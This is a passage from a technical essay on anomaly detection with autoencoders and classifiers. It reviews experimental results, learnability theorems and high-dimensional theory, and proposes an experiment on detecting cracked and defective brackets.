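The most striking improvement was on degraded photographs, where the plain autoencoder had done no better than chance. Yamaç and colleagues altered clean photographs with artificial blur, noise, resizing and compression. Over 16 test settings, the average AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.929, and to 0.941 with the second stage. The detector also worked on rain and underwater images, which were not used in training.

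Some of this improvement may have come from the detector responding to differences between image collections. In the rain and underwater tests, the normal images were crops from DIV8K, a collection of very high-resolution photographs. When Yamaç and colleagues compared blurred frames from the GoPro collection with sharp frames of the same scenes, the AUROC was 0.947. It rose to 0.998 when they used DIV8K crops as the normal images instead.

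The reconstruction errors show a drawback that the AUROC does not capture. The next table converts the paper's average errors from decibels into typical errors per pixel, as a share of the brightness range.

| Images | Plain autoencoder | With push and pull |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean DIV8K crops | 0.11% | 0.6% |
| Sharp GoPro frames | 0.07% | 2.0% |
| Blurred GoPro frames | 0.07% | 3.9% |
| Rainy photographs (one of five sets) | 0.09% | 1.9% |

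With push and pull, the typical error on sharp GoPro frames is slightly higher than on rainy photographs. A threshold set on DIV8K crops and low enough to reject the rainy photographs would therefore also reject many sharp frames. The plain autoencoder copied the sharp frames as accurately as everything else. Training the network to reject rain also made it worse at copying clean images from an unfamiliar source, an ability that is the kind of generalisation wanted in representation learning.

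The training didn't help with every degradation either. On the mildest of five levels of realistic motion blur, the AUROC fell from 0.727 for the plain autoencoder to 0.608 with push and pull. At the strongest level it rose from 0.572 to 0.999.

Making a network copy less does not help if it already loses too much of the normal data. Yamaç and colleagues also tested a pretrained autoencoder with about 100 times as many weights as their small one, taken from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It lost fine detail, so its typical error was 4.2% on clean video frames but only 1.4% on the most strongly blurred versions. Its AUROC was 0.035, meaning it almost always ranked the blurred frame as more normal than the clean one. This network would be a better detector if it preserved more detail.

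### Do the features become less useful?

Yamaç and colleagues predicted that a better detector moves the features of anomalies towards those of normal data, and so may make the anomalies harder for a later classifier to recognise. They tested part of this prediction on MNIST by comparing features before and after the second stage, in 16 combinations of normal digits and training options.

With push and pull, anomalies moved closer to the normal classes in all 16 cases, by all four measures. The median distance from an anomaly to the centre of the nearest normal class fell by 2% to 21%. The normal classes also became easier to tell apart, because each class shrank faster than the distance between classes. With plain reconstruction, anomalies moved closer by all four measures in 14 cases, but usually by no more than 1% or 2%, and the normal classes became easier to tell apart in only seven.

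The results confirm that anomalies move closer to normal inputs, but not that they become harder to separate, because Yamaç and colleagues didn't train a classifier to recognise anomalies from the two sets of features. Anomalies that move closer can still be easy to separate as long as they don't overlap with normal inputs. The 1s that became 7s suggest that some information disappears, but a classifier might still distinguish them from real 7s.

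They did train classifiers in a different experiment, on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They pretrained a two-stage network on about 165,000 recordings without labels, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise diagnoses and other properties. The second stage improved the AUROC on all five tasks, with the largest gain from 0.892 to 0.928 and the smallest from 0.945 to 0.948. An existing network with the same total depth scored lower on every task.

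This experiment doesn't test the prediction, so the result doesn't contradict it. The second stage for ECGs learned by filling in hidden parts of the features, and the paper's description of this training doesn't mention a push. The training data also came partly from a database of irregular heartbeats, so the network also learned to represent abnormal recordings. The result shows that a second stage can improve features, but not that a network trained to reject an abnormality keeps enough information to diagnose it.

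### Training on chosen outliers

Outlier exposure uses real images from another source instead of artificial disturbances. It applies to classifiers that flag an input when they are unsure of its class. The loss is

(average of CE(f(x), y) over normal data) + w · (average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers)

CE is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, and w sets how much the outliers count. The target for a normal image is its correct class, y. The target for an outlier is u, which gives every class the same probability, so with ten classes the ideal prediction is 10% for each. The accepted set contains the inputs on which the classifier is confident, so this training removes the outliers and anything the network treats similarly from that set.

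In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes in most of their tests. It didn't help with handwritten digits, probably because they look so unlike the photographs used as outliers.

It also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and especially under covariate shift, where accuracy fell by over 10%. Li and colleagues attribute this to training the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large and varied set of inputs. A noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but it is also unfamiliar, so the network's training lowers its confidence. The comparison used one architecture and one set of outliers, so the drop in accuracy might be larger or smaller with other combinations.

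An alternative is to give the classifier an extra class for outliers, instead of detecting them by low confidence in the normal classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The network had learned a boundary that separated its training examples, and the hamsters were on the same side of it as the normal classes.

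### Accepting a new camera but not a new object

Some methods aim to classify inputs correctly under covariate shift while still rejecting new classes. SCONE, from *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023), trains on labelled normal data and on unlabelled data collected after deployment. The unlabelled data include ordinary normal inputs, normal inputs under covariate shift, and inputs from new classes.

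SCONE trains the detector to reject as much of this mixture as it can while keeping labelled normal inputs on the accepted side by a wide margin. Normal inputs under covariate shift tend to resemble the labelled ones, so the margin usually keeps them on the accepted side too. Inputs from new classes are further away, so the detector rejects them. At the factory, the unlabelled data might be a week of photographs from the new camera, including a few stray hinges.

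This gives the model information that the original photographs lacked. But in SCONE's standard setup the unlabelled data contain the same kinds of shift as the test data, so success there doesn't show that the detector would accept photographs from a second new camera, or reject a kind of object that never appeared that week. The margin also works only if the new camera changes the features less than a new object does. If a hairline crack changes them less than the camera does, no margin will let the detector accept the new camera's photographs and still reject the crack.

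*The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) deals with the conflict in outlier exposure by separating uncertainty about which class an input belongs to from uncertainty about whether it comes from a familiar distribution. Suppose a network outputs the evidence for each class as a number. Evidence of 90 for "cat" and 10 for "dog" gives the same class probabilities as evidence of 9 and 1, but the total is ten times as large. Training can therefore lower the total for outliers without changing the class probabilities, and the detector can flag inputs with a low total.

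A noisy photograph of a cat might then have a low total and still receive the right label, so improving the detector no longer requires making the classifier worse. Whether the detector should flag the photograph remains an open question. The method also still needs outliers for training, and the choice of outliers matters as it does in ordinary outlier exposure.

### Separate models for features and for flagging

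The engineer could also avoid the conflict by using two models. One would be a general network that represents as many kinds of image as possible, and she would never train it to reject anything. The other would be a narrow detector trained only on intact brackets. When the detector flagged a photograph, she could use the general network's features for further analysis.

The two models can share most of their weights. In the two-stage autoencoder of Yamaç and colleagues, the second stage changes the features of a 1 towards those of a 7. The first stage is frozen, so its original features remain available. The detector measures the difference between the two sets of features, and a later classifier can use the original set, so it is unaffected by any information the second stage loses. This works only for anomalies whose distinguishing features the first stage preserves. The first stage had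 already removed most of what distinguishes an 8 from the normal digits, so the second stage changed the features of most 8s very little.

Using two models protects the features but doesn't improve the detector. If the detector flags every photograph from the new camera, the general network's ability to handle them doesn't help. Li and colleagues argue that many users would prefer a model that handles mild covariate shift, such as images from a different hospital, to one that flags it. For those users, the detector must also learn to accept the shift, which requires the same extra information a single model would need.

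Some anomalies may also be close to the normal data by any measure the detector uses. When 4, 5 and 7 were the normal digits, 87% of 9s were missed by both the image error and the change in features. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to measuring distance pixel by pixel, since a 9 can differ from a 4 by only a short stroke. A separate network might represent that stroke perfectly, but the detector would still need to learn that the stroke matters more than the many larger differences between handwritten 4s.

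## What would a theory of complex models have to prove?

A theory of complex models can't prove that a detector works against every kind of anomaly, because no detector does. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider detectors that give each input a score and flag it according to that score. They prove that any such detector does no better than guessing on some distribution of anomalies, even if it uses the exact distribution of the normal data.

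The proof relies on many inputs having the same score. Replacing each normal input with one particular input that has the same score produces a new distribution Q, which differs from P but has exactly the same scores. Whatever the threshold, the detector flags the same share of Q as of P, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose the normal data are pairs of independent readings from a standard Gaussian, and the detector scores each pair by its density, which depends only on the pair's distance from the origin. Moving every pair onto the diagonal without changing that distance makes the two readings equal, which independent readings almost never are, but leaves every score unchanged. A detector that compared the two readings would detect the change, but it would miss some other distribution.

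Each of these anomalies, taken alone, could also have been a normal input. If anomalies and normal inputs didn't overlap, flagging inputs where the density of normal inputs is zero would catch every anomaly, but a finite number of training examples isn't enough to determine where that density is zero.

### What normal data can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues' *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends their 2022 paper on whether more training data would eventually solve the problem. They call detection learnable if some training procedure approaches the best detector in its class as the number of normal examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pairing of normal data and anomalies under consideration. In ordinary classification, limiting the complexity of the classifiers is enough to guarantee this for any data, but in anomaly detection it isn't. If every pairing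 is possible, detection isn't learnable with any class of detectors worth considering.

One reason is that normal and anomalous readings can overlap. Suppose a gauge shows only "low" or "high", and that all intact brackets and half of the cracked ones read low. If a share r of all brackets are cracked, accepting low readings gives an error rate of r/2, while rejecting them gives 1 − r. Accepting is better only if r is below 2/3, and we can't estimate r from training data that contain only intact brackets.

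Ruling out overlap isn't enough either. For sufficiently large fully connected ReLU networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is then learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Photographs with 65,536 pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel meet this condition, as there are about 10¹⁵⁷⁸²⁶ possible images. But without further assumptions, any image missing from the training set could be an anomaly, so the only safe detector accepts exactly the images it has seen. If there were N equally likely normal images, a detector trained on N randomly drawn photographs would reject about 37% of them.

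*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the training procedure collect examples until it has enough, so the number can depend on the normal data. Even then, if the only assumption is that normal inputs and anomalies don't overlap, no procedure can keep its expected error below r(1 − r) in every case, where r is the fraction of inputs that are anomalies. If half the inputs are anomalies, that bound is 25%. This result disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues. Detection does become learnable under further assumptions.

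| Known in advance, besides the absence of overlap | Learnable if the sample can grow as needed? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | No | No |
| Anomalies are at least a certain distance from all normal inputs | Yes | Yes, if the normal data also have a known maximum spread |
| The density of the normal data, or of the anomalies, changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the normal data also have a known maximum spread |
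| The normal data fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | No |

In the second row, the detector accepts everything within the known distance of a training example. It can't accept an anomaly, and it covers more of the normal data as the training set grows. Covering most of the normal data may take a very large training set. Suppose normal brackets vary evenly in 20 independent directions, each over a range of 1, and the known distance is 0.5. A 20-dimensional ball of that radius fills about one forty-millionth of the region, so covering 99% of it takes at least about 40 million photographs.

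Gradual changes in density make it easier to detect anomalies that are close to the normal data, such as hairline cracks. If the normal density has to fall smoothly to zero before the anomalies begin, few normal inputs can lie near the border, so rejecting a thin layer there causes few false alarms. Convexity is less plausible for photographs, because it would require the average of a left-hand and a right-hand bracket to count as normal.

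Fang and colleagues also prove a positive result that relies on knowing where anomalies can occur. They assume that normal inputs and anomalies together fill a known region fairly evenly, and that some detector of limited complexity separates them perfectly. Any part of the region that the normal data leave empty must then belong to the anomalies. Training can therefore select the detector that accepts the smallest set containing all the training examples.

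These theorems show that a suitable procedure exists. They don't show that training an autoencoder to minimise its reconstruction error is such a procedure.

### A formal target

A useful theorem about trained networks has to specify which anomalies it covers. The statement below is a proposal, not a published theorem. Let A be the accepted set of the trained detector, P the distribution of normal data, and 𝒬 a stated class of anomaly distributions. The theorem should show that

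P(A) ≥ 1 − a, and Q(A) ≤ b for every Q in 𝒬

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples and starting weights. The engineer might want a = 0.01 and b = 0.05, with 𝒬 covering every mixture of visible cracks longer than 2 mm. The detector would then reject at most 1% of intact brackets and miss at most 5% of those cracks. It is enough to prove the bound for each type of crack separately, because the share accepted from a mixture is the weighted average of the shares accepted from its parts.

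The class can't include everything the engineer would like to catch. If half the cracks are on the side facing away from the camera, photographs of those brackets look exactly like photographs of intact ones. A detector that accepts 99% of intact brackets then misses at least 49.5% of all cracks.

For the representation, let f be the encoder and 𝒯 a stated class of new tasks, each with its own inputs and correct answers. The theorem should show that

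for every T in 𝒯, some simple predictor h has average loss L_T(h ∘ f) ≤ c

One task might be to estimate the length of a crack from the features using a linear formula.

The two goals conflict if both classes contain the same inputs and one score serves both. Suppose one of the tasks is to reconstruct cracked brackets with the detector's own decoder, with an average error of at most c. The detector flags an input if its error exceeds τ. By Markov's inequality, at most a share c/τ of the cracked brackets can have an error that large, so

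Q(A) ≥ 1 − c/τ

If c is a tenth of τ, at least 90% of the cracked brackets pass, although the engineer would tolerate only 5%. No architecture or training method can avoid this. But if the task is to estimate crack length and the detector uses a different score, the inequality doesn't apply and one network may achieve both goals. The two goals are also compatible if 𝒯 contains only intact brackets photographed with a new camera and 𝒬 contains only cracked brackets.

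### What the proof has to cover

A low training loss doesn't determine A, so the theorem has to describe the solution that training reaches. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one million equally likely normal inputs and 10,000 anomalies that never occur among them. A model moves 1% of the probability from the normal inputs to the anomalies, split equally. Each anomaly then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and each normal input has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model ranks every anomaly above every normal input, but its average loss on normal data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256. With 100 anomalies, moving just 0.01% of the probability produces the same ranking, and the loss rises only to 13.8156.

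The result also has to apply to networks with many layers, convolution, attention, normalisation and bottlenecks, because these parts change what a network accepts. For example, as layers were added, the convolutional networks trained on a single handwritten 7 went from copying their input to recalling the 7. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Schirrmeister and colleagues that replacing the convolutional layers in Glow with fully connected ones made it better at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at modelling the normal data. A proof for fully connected networks may therefore not hold for convolutional ones.

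The bound has to hold for finite training sets and for most starting weights, not just on average, because an engineer trains only one network or a few. Suppose nine out of ten random seeds produce a detector that misses 1% of cracks, and the tenth produces one that misses 90%. The average miss rate is 9.9%, which describes none of the detectors. In Bouman and Heskes's digit experiments, the low-error areas varied from seed to seed.

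Linear and ReLU autoencoders can accept inputs at any distance from the training data in some directions but not in others, so a theory that covers only nearby inputs isn't enough. A theorem should state which distant inputs the detector accepts, or the distance within which its guarantee holds.

Finally, the theory should predict measurements not yet made. The explanations for the high density of house-number images all came after the result. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high density to errors in the models, which assign density to images that should have none. They assume that no house number could come from the true distribution of CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that nobody can test this. An explanation that predicted on which new pairs of datasets the models would fail, and by how much, would be more convincing.

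### Networks with very many inputs

A network with thousands of inputs has too many weights to follow one by one. But if the number of inputs, D, grows without limit while the number of hidden units, K, stays fixed, a few averages can describe the whole network. Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, use this approach for autoencoders with one hidden layer. The output is

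x̂ = Σ vₖ g(λₖ), with λₖ = wₖ · x / √D

where wₖ and vₖ are the encoder and decoder weights of hidden unit k, and g is the activation function. If we also write νₖ = vₖ · x / D, the squared error per input value is

‖x‖²/D − 2 Σ νₖ g(λₖ) + Σ (vₖ · vₗ / D) g(λₖ) g(λₗ)

The second sum runs over all pairs k and l. The input x affects this error only through its length and the 2K numbers λₖ and νₖ. If the inputs are Gaussian, these numbers are Gaussian too, so their variances and covariances determine the average error. A network with three hidden units and 1,000 inputs has 6,000 weights, but 27 numbers are enough to calculate its average error on data with a known total variance.

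Refinetti and Goldt split these numbers by the principal directions of the data and derive equations for how they change during training. The inputs vary strongly in a few directions and contain weak noise in the others. In the equation for the encoder, the rate of learning for each direction is proportional to its variance, so the network learns the directions with the most variance first. Its error stays almost constant until it learns another direction, then drops and levels off again. The plateaus match the error of PCA with one direction, then two, and so on.

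Suppose normal data vary in three directions, with variances of 50, 30 and 20, and contain almost no noise. The total error starts at about 100 and falls to 50, then 20, then nearly zero. In a linear network, an anomaly along the third direction keeps a large error until the last drop, after which the network copies it. The stopping time can therefore determine which anomalies go undetected.

A simulation with 1,000 inputs and three hidden units agreed well with the equations. The equations also accurately described how the error changed for networks trained on CIFAR-10, although real photographs aren't Gaussian. The analysis explains why sigmoid networks fail if the encoder and decoder share their weights, and why ReLU networks need to learn their biases. Kernel theory doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, and learning features requires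 the weights to move far from them.

The equations come from statistical physics methods, and Refinetti and Goldt conjecture that they are exact in the limit but leave the proof to future work. Refinetti and Goldt also assume that every training step uses a new input, so the equations can't show when a network starts to recall a finite training set. The equations describe the average error over normal data, but the set of inputs a detector accepts depends on the errors of individual inputs, including those from other distributions.

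### Structure that PCA can't see

In the analysis by Refinetti and Goldt, a nonlinear network does no better than PCA at reconstruction. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) constructs data for which nonlinearity improves the features. Each input contains two fixed patterns, u and v, in varying amounts λ and ν, plus noise. The pattern u adds variance, so PCA can find it. Rescaling the data along v makes the variance in that direction equal to that of the noise, which hides v from PCA.

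The amounts λ and ν depend on each other but are uncorrelated. For example, let λ be a standard Gaussian and let ν = λ² − 1. Then ν is large whenever λ is far from zero in either direction. The average of λν is zero, because positive and negative values of λ cancel, but the average of λ²ν is 2. The network can use this relationship to find v.

Conde Mendes and colleagues study an autoencoder with a single hidden unit that uses the same weights w to encode and decode. If w has squared length d, where d is the number of inputs, and s = w · x / √d, the reconstruction error is

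‖x‖² + σ(s)² − 2sσ(s)

where σ is the activation function. The weights affect only the last two terms. For a linear unit these add up to −s², so training responds only to variance and can't find v. For a ReLU they equal −s² when s is positive and 0 otherwise, so training also responds to whether the distribution of s is lopsided. In the example, combining u with v makes it lopsided, while u alone does not.

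For tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetric about zero, the last two terms are the same for s and −s, so tanh can't use this lopsidedness and misses v. If the relationship first shows up in the average of λ³ν instead of λ²ν, tanh finds v and the ReLU doesn't. GELU and sigmoid units can find v in both cases, though not for every distribution of the first type. A theorem about "nonlinear autoencoders" that ignored the activation function would therefore be wrong for some of them.

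The linear network still has the lower reconstruction error on new data, because PCA is optimal for reconstruction. But the nonlinear network captures both patterns, so its features would be better for a task that depends on v. Ranking the two networks by test error would therefore put them in the wrong order for that task.

This also affects anomaly detection. If the anomalies contain the same amounts of u and v as normal inputs, but λ and ν vary independently, the covariance is unchanged, so every linear autoencoder has the same average error on them as on normal inputs. A detector would have to use the relationship between λ and ν to identify them.

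Conde Mendes and colleagues analyse both unlimited data and training sets whose size grows in proportion to d. For the second case, they use an algorithm that many researchers believe no other efficient algorithm can beat on such problems, and estimate that recovering either pattern requires more than d/(E[λ²])² examples. With 65,536 pixels and an average λ² of 2, that would be 16,384 photographs. This is the threshold for recovering the patterns better than chance, not for recovering them accurately or detecting anomalies. Part of the analysis relies on the replica method, a calculation from statistical physics whose results need a separate proof.

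Other work adds individual components of real networks. Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections*, derive the test error of two-layer linear denoising autoencoders that have more weights than the training data can determine. The networks have a bottleneck, and some also have a skip connection that carries the input past it. This connection can make the result depend less on the particular training sample. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) studies autoencoders that fill in hidden parts of their inputs, and uses the replica method to describe these networks with a few numbers.

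*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2018) proves that gradient descent, given suitable starting weights and settings, can recover the parameters of three simple kinds of data, including mixtures of Gaussians. This is the kind of result needed, since it describes what training reaches, but it covers only two-layer networks whose layers share weights.

### How existing theories compare with the target

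| Theory | Solution reached by training | Architectures covered | Finite data and random seeds | Distant inputs | Tests on trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear autoencoders | Yes | Linear layers only | Yes | Yes, exactly | Explains some failures of nonlinear networks, but not how often they occur |
| Kernel theory | Yes, for extremely wide networks | Mostly two-layer ReLU networks | Finite data, with random starting weights | Growth along straight lines, but not the accepted set | Ordinary networks also grew almost linearly outside the training range |
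| Networks with very many inputs | Yes, but partly without proof | Mostly one hidden layer with few units | New inputs at every step, or a sample proportional to the number of inputs | No | Matches the error curve on CIFAR-10 |
| Patch theory of diffusion models | Assumes the best denoiser under two restrictions | Convolution; less accurate with attention | Uses the actual training images; one prediction for all seeds | Gives an output for any input, but the tests used generated images | Predicts individual images after fitting the patch size |
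| Subspace geometry | Assumes that the network returns the nearest point in its range | Any network that meets this assumption | No | Yes, if the assumption holds | Correctly predicted how features would move |

The theory of linear autoencoders comes closest to the formal target because it gives the accepted set A exactly, so one can calculate Q(A) directly for a given Q. But it covers only models that must accept every mixture of normal inputs.

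Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory makes the most detailed predictions about convolutional networks, but it doesn't prove that training produces the denoiser it describes. Even with that proof, the theory would still need to cover inputs unlike the training data, and its predictions would need to be converted into error rates for a detector.

Yamaç and colleagues describe their approach as predicting first and measuring afterwards. They predicted the direction in which the features of anomalies would move but not how far, which made their prediction harder to refute than one that specified both.

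### An experiment that could refute a theory

Cracks and missing screw holes would make a good test, because different accounts of autoencoders make different predictions about them.

| If the network | Cracked bracket | Bracket with a missing hole |
|---|---|---|
| copies its input | Passes | Passes |
| recalls patches from anywhere in the training images | Flagged | Passes |
| recalls whole training images | Flagged | Flagged |

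The researchers would generate artificial photographs of brackets so that they knew the exact distribution of positions, angles and lighting. They would choose several depths, filter sizes and training-set sizes for a convolutional autoencoder. For each combination, the theory would have to predict the share of cracks and missing holes that go undetected. Before anyone trained a network, the researchers would publish these predictions and the rule for setting the threshold, such as a 1% false alarm rate on a separate set of intact brackets.

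A second team would train 50 networks for each combination, each with new training images and starting weights, and test each one on 100,000 images of each fault. This would keep the random error in a measured share of about 5% below 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the theory predicts that at most 5% of cracks pass, with a probability of at least 95% over training runs. If the theory is right, two or three of the 50 networks might still exceed the limit by chance, but eight or more would do so only about 0.3% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the theory.

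The second team should also search for unexpected images that the detector accepts, as Bouman and Heskes did by decoding points from the feature space. A single such image would refute a theory meant to describe A exactly. A theory that only bounds Q(A) would still hold if such images were rare enough under every Q in its class.

The experiment would be most informative at depths where the network changes from copying to recall. A theory that predicts the change at five layers is wrong if the change happens at 15, even if very shallow and very deep networks behave as it predicts. If the network passed cracks but flagged missing holes, none of the three accounts in the table could explain the result.
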